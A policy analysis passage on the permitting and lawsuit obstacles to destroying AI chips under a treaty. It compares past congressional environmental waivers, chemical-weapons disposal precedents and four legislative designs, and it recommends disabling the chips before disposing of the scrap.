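- **An air permit for its generators.** Data centers usually keep diesel or gas generators for power cuts, and some run turbines while they wait for a grid connection. State or local regulators issue most of these permits.
- **A grid connection.** The utility may have to build new lines or a substation first.
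- **Water and sewer service.** Some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water, and the local system may not have enough.
- **Zoning approval.** The local government can refuse it or attach conditions, often after a public hearing.

BAAJA would help with few of these steps, because they mostly depend on state law, local officials and utilities. It would help more if construction affected wetlands or needed another federal permit.

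The September draft of the law also requires data centers that draw at least 20 megawatts to pay for the grid infrastructure they need, according to Contractor's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 Hopes to Modernize Federal* (2026). If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts would power roughly 14,000 chips. Most sites for small clusters would fall below the threshold.

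NEPA might not apply to a private consolidation site either. BAAJA excludes federal loans and grants from NEPA review unless the government exercises substantial control over how the recipient uses the money, so the government could help pay for private data-center space without a federal study. If it instead bought and converted a building, it would be in much the same position as DHS at Williamsport. A federal owner would generally not need local zoning approval, but it would need state air permits because Congress has waived the government's immunity from them.

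Public opposition could slow local approvals. Anger over data centers and electricity prices helped Democrats in the November 2026 elections, according to the Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026), and Oregon's two senators tried to amend BAAJA to ban data centers on public land. Residents might object to a monitored site for the same reasons, even though its purpose would be to restrict AI.

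Switching the chips off would avoid much of the trouble. A guarded warehouse full of idle chips needs no backup turbines, little cooling and only an ordinary electricity supply. The chips' owners would lose the use of them, but the country could meet the deadline and move the chips again once a suitable data center was ready. Negotiators could also set deadlines by cluster size, with the largest clusters registered first, since those are the most dangerous and the least likely to need moving.

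### Who could sue?

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. BAAJA's requirement of "direct harm" may make this harder for people who object mainly to a faulty procedure.

| Plaintiff | Injury it could claim | Main obstacle to a NEPA suit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | Dust, noise, traffic or water shortages | They must live close enough to show direct harm |
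| Environmental groups | The same, through a member who lives or works nearby | They need such a member |
| States and cities | Damage to their land, roads or sewers | They must show more than a policy disagreement |
| Chip owners | Loss of their property | Courts generally reject NEPA claims based only on financial loss |

States have been the strongest plaintiffs. Maryland won its injunction, and South Carolina's governor lost the plutonium case but had standing to bring it. States also issue many of the permits, so a state that opposes a site could delay it without suing.

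Opponents who make little progress under NEPA may turn to the Clean Air Act or RCRA. Both let citizens sue over violations, but plaintiffs must usually give the violator and regulators at least 60 days' notice, which gives the operator time to fix the problem. RCRA allows immediate suits over some hazardous-waste violations, but a shredding site would have few of these because of the federal exemptions for recycled scrap.

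Some states, including California, have their own environmental review laws for state and local approvals. BAAJA does not remove the state court remedies under those laws. A private consolidation site in California could therefore be easier to stop than a federal one.

Chip owners might also try to sue under BAAJA. It bars federal agencies from revoking the permits of a fully permitted private project or interfering with its "operation at normal capacity", according to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA*. A data-center company with federal permits could argue that an order to remove its chips would interfere with its operation in this way. If the company won, it could recover its legal fees and some costs of delay, plus 25 to 50 percent of its construction costs if the agency had acted in bad faith.

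The claim would probably fail if Congress had ordered the destruction, because BAAJA exempts action taken under any applicable law. But the agency would have to prove that the exemption applied. A president who relied on the treaty alone, or on a loosely worded statute, would be in a weaker position.

### A request to stop shredding a month before the deadline

Suppose the government converts a warehouse into a shredding site and begins work under a categorical exclusion. Thirty days before the treaty deadline, a local group asks a court to close the site, arguing that the agency should have written an EA and that lead dust is escaping. The site works at the earlier rate of 2,740 chips a day, so about 82,000 chips remain.

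The group's first problem would be timing, because its NEPA claim would be too late if the agency had announced its decision more than 150 days before the group sued. The opponents at Tooele missed a longer limit of six years.

If the group sued in time, it would have to meet the four-part test from *Winter v. NRDC* and BAAJA's additional requirement. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar exercises because the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales.

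**Likely success.** In the spring of 2026, the missing environmental assessment might have been enough to show likely success, as it was in Maryland. Under BAAJA, the group at the shredding site could be right about NEPA and still lose, because it must also show a substantial likelihood that the site violates another federal law. Running a shredder without a required air permit could be such a violation. At Tooele in 1996, the opponents lost on the facts because the Army had studies and state permits.

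The group would have a serious argument for irreparable harm if it had measurements showing lead dust beyond the fence, because lead can cause lasting damage, especially to children. Without such measurements, a month of filtered emissions would probably not be enough. A bad accident at Tooele could have done far more harm, but the judge there did not think one was likely.

The group would have a much stronger argument on the balance of hardship than the plaintiffs at Tooele had. By the Army's estimates, storing the weapons there was far more dangerous than burning them, so an injunction could have hurt the people who asked for it. Storing chips in a guarded room would not endanger the neighbors. The government could also truck the chips to another shredder, which the Army could not do with its rockets. The easier the chips were to move, the less closing the site would harm the government.

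On the public interest, the government would have a stronger case than in 1996, when the destruction deadline was more than eight years away and the CWC was not yet in force. Missing a treaty deadline could give another country an excuse to keep its own chips. Anyone who diverted the remaining 82,000 chips could use them to reach the draft's banned level of training in less than four hours. But a judge might doubt that a short delay mattered if the chips were switched off and inspectors were watching them.

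The group would probably lose if it relied on the missing EA. It would have a real chance of winning if it could prove a violation of air or waste law, though a judge might order better filters or shorter hours instead of closing the site.

Even a weak case could make the agency miss the deadline if a judge granted a short emergency order before deciding on an injunction. The one in Maryland lasted five weeks, which would be long enough. BAAJA's limits would probably discourage a judge from issuing such an order over NEPA alone, but a judge could still issue one over a missing air permit. The agency could protect itself by getting its permits early and arranging for a second site to take the chips.

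## How has Congress waived or shortened environmental requirements before?

Congress has relaxed environmental law for favored projects in several ways. The narrowest lets the President suspend one waste rule at one air base, and the broadest lets a cabinet secretary set aside almost any law that might slow a border wall. No court appears to have struck down any of the exemptions described below. The time they saved is harder to estimate because most of the projects also faced other delays.

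The table lists the main exemptions that Congress enacted, from narrowest to broadest.

| Exemption | What it removes | Lawsuits that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential exemption under RCRA | Chosen waste requirements at one federal facility, for up to a year at a time | A claim that the exemption is not in the country's paramount interest |
| Building Chips in America Act, 2024 | NEPA review of some subsidized chip factories | Claims under all other laws |
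| Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act, 1973 | Further NEPA review, and most court review of federal approvals | Constitutional claims, and claims that officials exceeded the act, within 60 days |
| Mountain Valley Pipeline provision, 2023 | Almost all court review of the pipeline's permits | Claims that the provision is invalid or that an agency exceeded it, in one appeals court only |
| Border-barrier waiver, 1996 and 2005 | Any legal requirement the Secretary of Homeland Security chooses | Constitutional claims, within 60 days |

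### Presidential exemptions for federal sites

Under RCRA, the President may exempt an executive-branch facility from a waste requirement, including a state one, if he finds this to be "in the paramount interest of the United States". The exemption lasts up to a year, and he must make a new finding to renew it. Each January he must report the previous year's exemptions to Congress and give his reasons. He may not grant an exemption for lack of money unless he asked Congress for the money and Congress refused.

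The Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act contain similar powers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The power in the Safe Drinking Water Act has no time limit.

Presidents have rarely used the RCRA power. In 1980 President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a base in Puerto Rico, from RCRA and other environmental laws. The government planned to house Cuban and Haitian refugees there. In 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the Energy Department had to get a hazardous-waste permit for its Oak Ridge nuclear weapons plant or ask the President for an exemption.

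The best-known case concerned a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51. Former workers and a worker's widow sued the Air Force, alleging that it had illegally stored and burned hazardous waste there. In a second suit, they accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish the results. After they sued, the EPA inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995 but kept the report secret.

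The district judge found that RCRA has no exception for classified information, so he told the EPA to publish the report or obtain a presidential exemption. On 29 September 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorized people. He left the rest of RCRA in force there.

The plaintiffs objected that this was a "rolling exemption", because officials could extend it to new documents by classifying them. The Ninth Circuit upheld the exemption in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). The judges reasoned that a President who can exempt a facility from all of RCRA can also exempt it from part, and that Congress had left the judgment about the paramount interest to him. But they also thought a citizen could sue over whether a particular exemption met that standard.

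The judges dismissed the suit against the Air Force because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold military secrets from a court, so that suit would have failed even without the exemption.

Clinton renewed the exemption in the White House's *Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location* (1996) and reported another renewal to Congress in its *Text of a Letter from the President* (1998). President George W. Bush was still renewing it in 2003, according to a White House memorandum. The exemption was meant to protect secrets rather than save time, so it gives little idea of how quickly an exempted plant could open.

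### Why the Army did not ask for one

In his 1993 thesis on chemical weapons, Bobrick considered the presidential exemption but rejected it. He thought it was not politically viable, citing a conversation with the Senate committee lawyer who had advised against his amendment on permits. He also saw no need for it without a true emergency, such as part of the stockpile deteriorating unexpectedly. The treaty deadline was then at least eleven years away, and he believed the Army had plenty of time to follow the ordinary rules.

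He was too optimistic about the time, but the exemption would have been a poor fit anyway. Tooele burned weapons for more than 15 years, so Presidents would have had to renew an exemption at least 15 times. Any of them could have let it lapse and left a working plant without a permit. An exemption would also have confirmed the fears of people who already believed the Army was hiding the risks.

No President appears to have used this power for the chemical weapons program, and the Army continued to apply for state permits. An exemption alone might not be enough to begin work, because since 2011 the destruction law itself has required the safeguards in a site's permits to be in place first.

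If a President exempts an activity from one environmental law, opponents may still rely on another. In January 2008 President Bush exempted the Navy's sonar exercises off California from a coastal protection law, again citing the paramount interest of the United States. The court's restrictions on sonar stayed in place because they also rested on NEPA. The Navy had to wait until November for relief from the Supreme Court in *Winter v. NRDC*.

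### Wider exemptions for the military

In the early 2000s the Pentagon argued that environmental rules were interfering with military training, and asked Congress for broader exemptions that would not need the President's approval each time. Congress granted some of them, from rules protecting migratory birds, marine mammals and wildlife habitat on military land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)*.

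The Endangered Species Act already allows a special committee to exempt a project from its protections, and requires the committee to do so if the Secretary of Defense finds the exemption necessary for national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002).

Congress was more willing to relax wildlife rules for the military than rules on pollution that could reach people living near a base. It did not accept the Pentagon's proposed exemptions from air pollution, hazardous waste and Superfund rules, and in 2008 GAO concluded that the Pentagon had not made a sound business case for them.

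### The proposal for uniform rules

In the 1990s some Pentagon officials suggested that Congress standardize environmental requirements for all the chemical weapons sites, which would have stopped states from setting different rules on matters such as the number of trial burns. The Army told GAO that this would make the program more stable, and GAO thought it could also help control costs.

GAO expected resistance from the affected states, local governments and environmental groups. It took no position on the idea because of the policy and legal consequences, but suggested that Congress might consider it along with several other changes. The Pentagon supported standardization but opposed three of the other ideas: postponing incineration, moving the weapons to fewer sites, and using the new plants to destroy other chemical warfare material.

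A House subcommittee discussed the suggestions at a hearing on 11 March 1997. GAO, which had only asked Congress to consider the changes, then recorded the matter as "Closed – Implemented". Its record mentions no legislation, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law creating uniform rules. State rules still differed more than twenty years later, as the dispute over Pueblo's detonation chambers showed.

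The Senate committee's lawyer told Bobrick that she and her colleagues had earlier considered having the EPA write a standard approach for the states to enforce. She decided it was better to let the Army work through the permits with each state.

The Army also tried to simplify the process without a new law. GAO reported that in 1996 the Pentagon set up a team of federal and state officials to track changes in environmental requirements, and that the Army began to review whether it could run fewer trial burns. GAO did not estimate how much time either measure, or uniform rules, would have saved. Uniform rules could have prevented some late changes to the health risk assessments, but the Army would still have had to build plants that passed their tests.

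### Exempting a type of project

In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion in subsidies for factories that make computer chips. A private factory that took this money could become a "major Federal action" under NEPA and need an environmental study. Some companies had started building before they knew whether they would get a grant, and they worried that a late review would interrupt the work.

President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act on 2 October 2024. Under the act, a subsidized factory is not a major federal action if it meets any one of three conditions:

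- Construction began by the end of 2024.
- The federal support consists only of loans or loan guarantees.
- Federal grants cover no more than 10 percent of the project's cost.

The exemption applies only to NEPA. A factory still needs air, water and hazardous-waste permits, and a state can still require its own environmental study. Micron's planned complex near Syracuse, for example, went through a full review under New York law and needed a federal permit to fill wetlands. The company broke ground in January 2026, 15 months after Biden signed the act.

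There seems to be no reliable estimate of the time saved. The first condition mainly helped factories already under construction, such as TSMC's in Arizona, where work had begun in 2021. The act removed the risk that work on these factories would be interrupted, but it could not have made construction start sooner. No court appears to have ruled on the exemption. The permitting law of December 2026 has since limited NEPA review of federal grants and loans more generally.

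### The Trans-Alaska Pipeline

Congress can also approve a project directly and bar courts from reviewing the permits. It did this in 1973 for an 800-mile oil pipeline across Alaska.

Environmental groups had sued in March 1970, and a judge stopped the project the following month. The Interior Department then spent two years on an environmental impact statement. In February 1973 the appeals court in Washington blocked the pipeline because an old law on pipelines across federal land let the builders use only 25 feet on each side of the pipe, and they needed much more for their machinery. The court did not decide the NEPA claims.

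In the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act, Congress ordered officials to issue the permits "without further action" under NEPA, although it could have changed the width limit and let the NEPA case continue. The Senate adopted that part after Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. President Nixon signed the act in November 1973, a month after Arab oil producers began an embargo against the United States.

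The act still gave the environment some protection. It replaced part of the review before construction with a rule that the pipeline's owners must pay for certain kinds of damage, even if they had not been careless. The government had also published a long study of the pipeline before the act passed.

The environmental groups do not seem to have challenged the act within the 60 days allowed. The Supreme Court later said the act had effectively ended the case. Oil began to flow in June 1977, a little over three and a half years after Nixon signed the act. The lawsuit had already delayed the project for about that long.

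The act may have saved less than three and a half years. The groups might have lost their NEPA claims quickly, since the government had finished its study by then. But another round of hearings and appeals could easily have taken a year or more, and if the government had lost, it would have had to do a new study.

### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries natural gas 303 miles from West Virginia to Virginia. Its owners began construction in 2018 and hoped to finish that year. The Fourth Circuit appeals court then repeatedly canceled federal permits for the project, mainly because agencies had not properly studied its effects on forests, streams and endangered species.

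In June 2023 Congress approved the Mountain Valley Pipeline as part of a law raising the federal debt limit. The law ratified the existing permits, gave the Army 21 days to issue any that were still missing, and removed the courts' power to review them, even in pending cases. It also sent any challenge to the provision itself to the appeals court in Washington, rather than to the judges who had canceled the permits.

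Opponents argued that Congress had violated the separation of powers by deciding cases that were still before the courts. The Fourth Circuit stopped work on parts of the route on 10 and 11 July while it considered the cases. The Supreme Court lifted those orders on 27 July without explanation, and the Fourth Circuit dismissed the cases for lack of jurisdiction on 11 August. One of its judges warned that Congress was coming close to deciding the cases for the courts.

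The opponents faced an unfavorable precedent. In *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that helped the government in two pending lawsuits over logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl. The justices reasoned that Congress had changed the logging law, which it may do even during a lawsuit, and had not told judges how to apply the old one.

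The pipeline opened on 14 June 2024, a year after Congress approved it and more than five years late. This is probably the clearest case of Congress saving time, because most of the pipe was already in the ground and missing or disputed permits were the main obstacle. The new lawsuits delayed the work by less than three weeks. But nobody knows how long the ordinary process would have taken, because the agencies had just reissued several permits and the Fourth Circuit might have accepted some of them.

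Congress passed both pipeline laws after judges had stopped construction. Tooele had no such court order for Congress to lift, but a similar law could have replaced the missing state permits at Anniston or Umatilla.

### The border-barrier waiver

The broadest waiver power covers barriers on the border with Mexico. In 1996 Congress ordered 14 miles of fencing near San Diego and let the Attorney General waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act to build it quickly. The last few miles stalled in 2004, when California's coastal agency objected that the plan would damage sensitive land near the ocean. The 1996 waiver did not cover the coastal protection law that gave the agency a say in the project.

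Congress responded with the REAL ID Act of 2005, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" that the Secretary decides, in his or her "sole discretion", must be waived to build border barriers and roads quickly. A waiver takes effect as soon as the government publishes it. An opponent who loses in the district court cannot go to an appeals court and can only ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, which it rarely does.

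In October 2007, Judge Ellen Huvelle temporarily stopped construction in a protected area along the San Pedro River in Arizona because the government had probably done too little environmental study. Sixteen days later, Secretary Michael Chertoff used the waiver to set aside about 20 laws, including NEPA and RCRA, and construction could resume.

The opponents then argued that Congress had given Chertoff so much discretion that he was effectively making law himself. Huvelle rejected this in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Chertoff* (2007), ruling that Congress had set a clear enough standard by allowing only waivers needed for quick construction. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2008. El Paso County, Texas, lost a similar challenge that year, and opponents of later barriers lost in California and Washington.

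The limits on court review still allowed some other kinds of claims. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed to consider whether Congress had authorized particular barriers near San Diego and Calexico. Two of the three judges ruled that it had, so the government won. Other opponents sued over the use of military money for the wall. A judge blocked some of that spending in 2019, but the Supreme Court let it continue two months later.

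The Arizona case suggests that a waiver can save months when a court has already stopped construction. The Department of Homeland Security could resume work there in a little over two weeks, while work at its Williamsport warehouse, where it had no such waiver, stopped for at least eight months. The two projects are too different for this gap to be a precise measure of the time saved.

A waiver removes only the legal causes of delay. On the San Diego fence project, the engineering and funding still took years after Chertoff waived the remaining laws in September 2005, and crews did not start filling the deep canyon that blocked the route until 2008.

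Much of the land along the border in Texas is privately owned. The Secretary cannot waive the constitutional duty to pay the owners, and some court cases over land for the barrier have lasted for years.

In 2023 GAO reported that barrier construction had also damaged wildlife habitat and cultural sites, including a hill in Arizona that the Tohono O'odham people consider sacred. Officials had sometimes consulted other agencies and tribes, but the waivers freed them from procedures that might have prevented some of the damage.

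## Should a chip destruction law waive these requirements, streamline them or keep them?

Congress should probably waive the few requirements that could delay disabling the chips and keep ordinary environmental law for the scrap. Someone could misuse a chip for as long as it works, but waiting for a permit to dispose of shredded metal doesn't carry that risk.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed argument about environmental waivers for AI chip destruction. The arguments below come from the wider debate over waivers and from the chemical weapons program, so applying them to chips takes a good deal of judgment.

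### Arguments for a waiver

The main argument for a waiver is that a treaty deadline could be shorter than the permitting process. The draft AI agreement gives a withdrawing country 12 months, while an environmental impact statement may take two years. But the government would need few new approvals if it used recyclers that already had their permits, because scrap sent for metal recovery is generally exempt from hazardous-waste permits. A waiver would save much more time if existing recyclers could not shred the chips finely enough and the government had to open new sites.

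Supporters of a waiver could also argue that delay at home gives other countries an excuse to stall. In a scenario Bobrick imagined in 1993, the US ambassador to the United Nations sits between the Russian and Iraqi delegations in 2004. Every other country has finished, but the ambassador asks for five more years because the Army still has no permits for Aberdeen, Blue Grass and Newport.

The United States needed a five-year extension, but Aberdeen and Newport finished before any of the mainland incinerators. Russia was also late, finishing in 2017. It is hard to show that the American delay made any other country slow down.

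A short delay could matter more for chips than for chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If a permit dispute left American chips intact for that long, China might reasonably hesitate to destroy its own. But China would mainly want to know that the American chips no longer worked, and inspectors could confirm this before anyone recycled the metal.

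Delay also leaves working chips open to theft or misuse. This is a good reason to let workers disable chips before regulators finish their reviews, but it does little to justify exempting the smelter that later melts the fragments.

### Arguments against a waiver

Regulators sometimes find real faults, as Oregon did during testing at Umatilla in 2002. A full waiver would have removed that check.

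A shredder is much simpler than a weapons incinerator, and dust monitors can show quickly whether its filters are working. Congress could therefore let shredding start without a permit but keep the emission limits, and require the operator to stop if the monitors showed a breach.

A careless program would be most likely to harm its workers and neighbors. Dust from shredded electronics can contain lead, and some connectors contain beryllium, which can cause permanent lung disease. Workplace safety law is separate from environmental permits, so a waiver limited to permits would leave it in force. A waiver as broad as the one for border barriers would let an official set aside workplace safety limits too.

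People living near a chip shredder would also gain less from speed than people near the chemical weapons did. In 1994 a committee of the National Academies found that storing the weapons was at least as dangerous to the public as disposing of them at every site, but idle chips do not endanger anyone nearby. Under a waiver, people near a shredder would have to accept some extra risk for a benefit shared by the whole world.

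Opponents would probably challenge a broad waiver under the Constitution, though such challenges have failed so far. Chip owners would have a better claim, because Congress cannot waive the duty to pay them for their chips. Congress could keep their claims from delaying destruction by letting them sue over the price but not for the return of the chips.

### Did public involvement save time?

Another objection to a waiver is that haste and secrecy turn people against a project and slow it down in the end. In 1996 the National Research Council made a similar argument about chemical weapons.

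That October, its committee on the Army's program published a letter titled *Public Involvement and the Army Chemical Stockpile Disposal Program*. A later National Research Council report reprints the recommendations. The committee defined public involvement as a formal process that gives people a chance to influence a decision, while the agency keeps the legal power to make it. It distinguished this from distributing information and from listening to concerns. The committee told the Army to take direct input from residents and explain how it had used their views. It also encouraged the Army to provide independent technical help to the citizens' commissions near the stockpiles.

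According to GAO, the committee concluded that the Army had already successfully involved the states and the public in its search for an alternative to incineration at Aberdeen and Newport, and that this showed how important such involvement was to a program's progress.

A second panel had held public forums near both sites in March 1996, after postponing them from February to give residents time to study the options. About 75 people attended the forum in Indiana, and about 50 attended each of the two in Maryland. In the National Research Council's *Review and Evaluation of Alternative Chemical Disposal Technologies* (1996), the panel cautioned that the speakers did not necessarily represent their communities.

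People at both sites said that the schedule should depend on safety, not on treaty obligations or statutory deadlines. They also wanted a guarantee that the plant would not take hazardous material from elsewhere after the stockpile was gone. The panel warned that mistrust of the Army could delay any method and so increase the risk from storage.

People near Newport wanted a complete process that left little hazardous material, while people near Aberdeen wanted the Army to consider partly treating the agent on site and finishing treatment at an existing waste plant elsewhere.

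Both sites finished early, which fits the committee's view. But their simpler stockpiles and the faster process adopted after September 2001 also helped, so their early finish is weak evidence that public involvement saves time.

The dispute over Newport's waste is a better test. In 2002 the Army decided to ship the liquid waste from Aberdeen and Newport to commercial plants, according to GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007). People at Aberdeen had suggested something similar, but people at Newport had asked for a different approach. The Army then needed about five years to find a plant that would take Newport's waste.

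| Destination | When the Army pursued it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perma-Fix, Dayton, Ohio | 2002 to early 2004 | The contract ended for lack of a discharge permit |
| DuPont, Deepwater, New Jersey | Early 2004 to January 2007 | DuPont withdrew, citing a "lengthy and arduous" approval process |
| Veolia, Port Arthur, Texas | April 2007 to September 2008 | The Army shipped the waste there for burning |

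The Ohio plan had caused considerable public concern. The governors of New Jersey and Delaware and thousands of residents opposed the DuPont plan, and environmental groups sued two weeks before the company withdrew, according to Water & Wastes Digest's *DuPont Will Not to Participate in US Army's VX Wastewater Proposal*. GAO found that the Army assigned no risk to permits or lawsuits when it compared the DuPont plan with treatment at Newport.

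These two failures support the committee's advice, but they suggest that the Army applied it too narrowly. The 1996 consultation was with people near the stockpiles, while much of the later opposition came from places that were going to receive the waste. The equivalent for chips would be consulting people near the data centers but not those near the smelter.

Port Arthur fits the committee's view less well. A local group said nobody had told the community about the shipments, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Army stops VX shipments until hearing*. The group's founder, Hilton Kelley, said nearby petrochemical plants had already filled the air with toxic pollution. Yet the shipments began only three months after DuPont withdrew.

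According to Mahall's *Court Rules in Army's Favor in the Newport Hydrolysate Shipments Case* (2008), opponents sued on 8 May 2007, and the Army paused the shipments in June and resumed them soon after the judge refused an injunction on 3 August. He dismissed the case in September 2008, after most of the waste had left Newport, according to JURIST's *US Army wins lawsuit over transportation of chemical waste* (2008).

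The attempt with apparently the least public consultation was therefore the fastest. It probably worked because Veolia already ran a hazardous-waste incinerator, so opponents had no new plant to block. For an official in charge of destroying chips, the better lesson is to choose sites that already have their permits, rather than to say little in advance. Using many sites would also give opponents more opportunities to stop part of the program.

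Later National Research Council committees continued to favor public involvement. The Council's *Systems and Technologies for the Treatment of Non-Stockpile Chemical Warfare Materiel* (2002) called it key to finishing the Army's related work on time. Another committee found that well-managed participation improves federal decisions and makes it more likely that agencies can carry them out, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Public Involvement Helpful to Environmental Decision Making* (2008). Port Arthur is only one case and does not refute these conclusions, but it shows that an agency can sometimes move quickly without local support.

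### Four ways to write the law

The table compares four designs. Verifiability means how easily foreign inspectors could confirm that the chips no longer worked. All the ratings are judgments, since no country has tried any of these designs on chips.

| Design | Speed | Legal risk | Environmental protection | Verifiability | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full waiver | High | Medium | Low | Medium | An accident, or a lack of US smelters |
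| One federal permit | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | Delay at the EPA, or a ruling against the permit |
| Existing law with decision deadlines | Low to medium | Low to medium | High | Medium to high | Regulators who refuse permits to avoid a rushed approval |
| Disable first, dispose later | High for disabling, low for disposal | Low to medium | Medium to high | High | A treaty that counts only final disposal as destruction |

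**Full waiver.** Congress could copy the border-barrier law and let an official set aside any federal or state requirement. Work could start almost immediately, but the waiver would not cover the Canadian and European smelters that might have to take the scrap.

A full waiver could also make the destruction slightly harder to verify. Permit reports, contracts and shipping papers show how much scrap left one site and arrived at another, and inspectors could compare these amounts with the number of chips on the treaty's register. If the waiver removed the duty to keep these records, inspectors would depend more on what they saw themselves. A serious accident could also persuade Congress to suspend the whole program.

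Congress could override state and local permit rules and have the EPA issue **a single federal permit** for every site. Bobrick drafted a similar amendment in 1993, though his kept a larger role for the states. This approach would settle in advance the kind of dispute that Colorado and the Army fought for seven years.

A federal regulator might not be faster. The plant on Johnston Atoll had a permit from the EPA and still ran years late, mainly for technical reasons. State agencies now do most hazardous-waste licensing, so the EPA might need more staff to take over this work. If a judge found the single permit unlawful, every site might have to stop at once.

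The federal permit would save time only if it replaced air permits and stricter state rules and left the recycling exemption unchanged. Otherwise, Congress would be requiring a permit for work that does not need one.

Congress could keep the present rules but give each regulator a deadline to decide, such as 60 days. The hardest part of this design is choosing what happens when a regulator misses the deadline. If the permit took effect automatically, a regulator who lacked information might refuse it just before the deadline, but the deadline would have little force if missing it had no consequence.

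The Clean Water Act has a similar deadline. A state has up to a year to decide whether to certify a project that needs a federal permit, and it loses the right to decide if it does not act in time. Some applicants withdrew and resubmitted their requests to restart the one-year period, until an appeals court rejected one such arrangement in 2019. For chips, it would be better to send an application to the EPA if the state misses the deadline, so that someone still reviews it.

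Regulators could also save time by reusing test results. In 2007 a National Research Council committee urged full use of a RCRA provision that allows data from earlier trial burns to replace new burns, according to Environmental Protection's *National Academies' Report Recommends Off-site Disposal for Secondary Waste* (2007). Dust measurements from one shredder could similarly support permits for identical machines at other sites.

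The law could separate disabling the chips from disposing of the scrap. Workers would shred the chips under inspection, at the data center or at a site nearby. The treaty deadline would apply only to the shredding, and ordinary law would govern the scrap.

Newport is the closest precedent. The Army began neutralizing VX there in May 2005, after the Ohio plan had failed, and stored the liquid waste on site. By December 2006 it had neutralized about 34 percent of the stockpile, but none of the waste had been treated. The disputes over treating the waste in New Jersey and Texas did not stop the Army from destroying the VX, which was the main danger. It finished on 8 August 2008, about six weeks before the judge dismissed the lawsuit.

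But the Army also admitted in court that the neutralized waste did not count as "destroyed" under the CWC, according to Facing South's *Nerve agent byproduct being shipped across the South, sparking environmental justice concerns* (2007). The treaty required further treatment. If an AI treaty used a similar definition, a dispute over a smelter could make the United States miss its deadline even if every chip was already in pieces.

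Storing waste could also require a permit. In 2003 PMATA, the Army office in charge of alternatives to incineration, noted that Newport would need a hazardous-waste permit to keep its waste on site for more than 90 days. Chip scrap meant for recycling would mostly be exempt from that limit, but the limit would still apply to any scrap that didn't qualify for the exemption.

Lawsuits over the scrap would also remain possible. In *The Sierra Club et al vs Gates et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, 2008), opponents of the Port Arthur shipments relied on RCRA, NEPA, the law on moving chemical weapons, and Indiana and Texas law. A similar lawsuit over chip scrap could delay recycling for years, but it would not keep any working chips in storage.

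Disabling first is probably the best of the four designs because it speeds up the step that the treaty needs done quickly. It would lose that advantage if the approved method required heat or chemicals, because that would take a specialized plant, which would need permits before it could operate.

### What a disable-first law would need to say

In plain words, the main clauses could be as follows. The time limits are only examples.

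1. A chip counts as destroyed when an inspector certifies that no fragment is larger than the size set in the treaty. From then on, the fragments are scrap and no longer count as chips under the treaty or the statute.
2. The agency must disable every covered chip by the treaty deadline. It then has two years to recycle or dispose of the scrap.
3. Workers may shred or crush chips in an existing building without a NEPA study or a federal, state or local environmental permit. They must remove batteries first, use dust filters and monitors, and avoid heat and chemicals.
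4. Emission limits and workplace safety laws still apply. If an operator breaks a limit, the site must stop until the operator fixes the problem, and the agency may move the remaining chips to another site.
5. The government takes ownership of the chips when it collects them, and it is responsible for the waste. Owners may sue over the price but may not delay the destruction.
6. A site may keep the scrap in closed containers for up to two years without a storage permit.
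7. All other federal and state environmental laws apply to the scrap. Recovering raw metal does not count as salvage.
8. At least 30 days before the first shipment to a recycling or disposal site, the agency must announce the destination, take comments from people there and explain how it used them. It must pay for an independent technical adviser if the local government asks for one.

The clause on disabling is a waiver, so some of the objections to waivers still apply to this design. But the waiver would cover only mechanical work in existing buildings, and it would end when the last chip had been broken up. Congress should also leave out a general duty to protect the environment like the one in the 1985 law, because such a duty could bring back the NEPA study.

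The clause that keeps other laws in force should expressly allow states to enforce the two-year limit on the scrap. Otherwise the agency could leave the scrap in storage indefinitely, since the treaty would no longer require anyone to move it.

Congress could not fix every weakness by itself. The treaty would have to use the same definition of destruction as the law, China would have to agree to a mechanical method, and there would have to be enough inspectors to certify the work.
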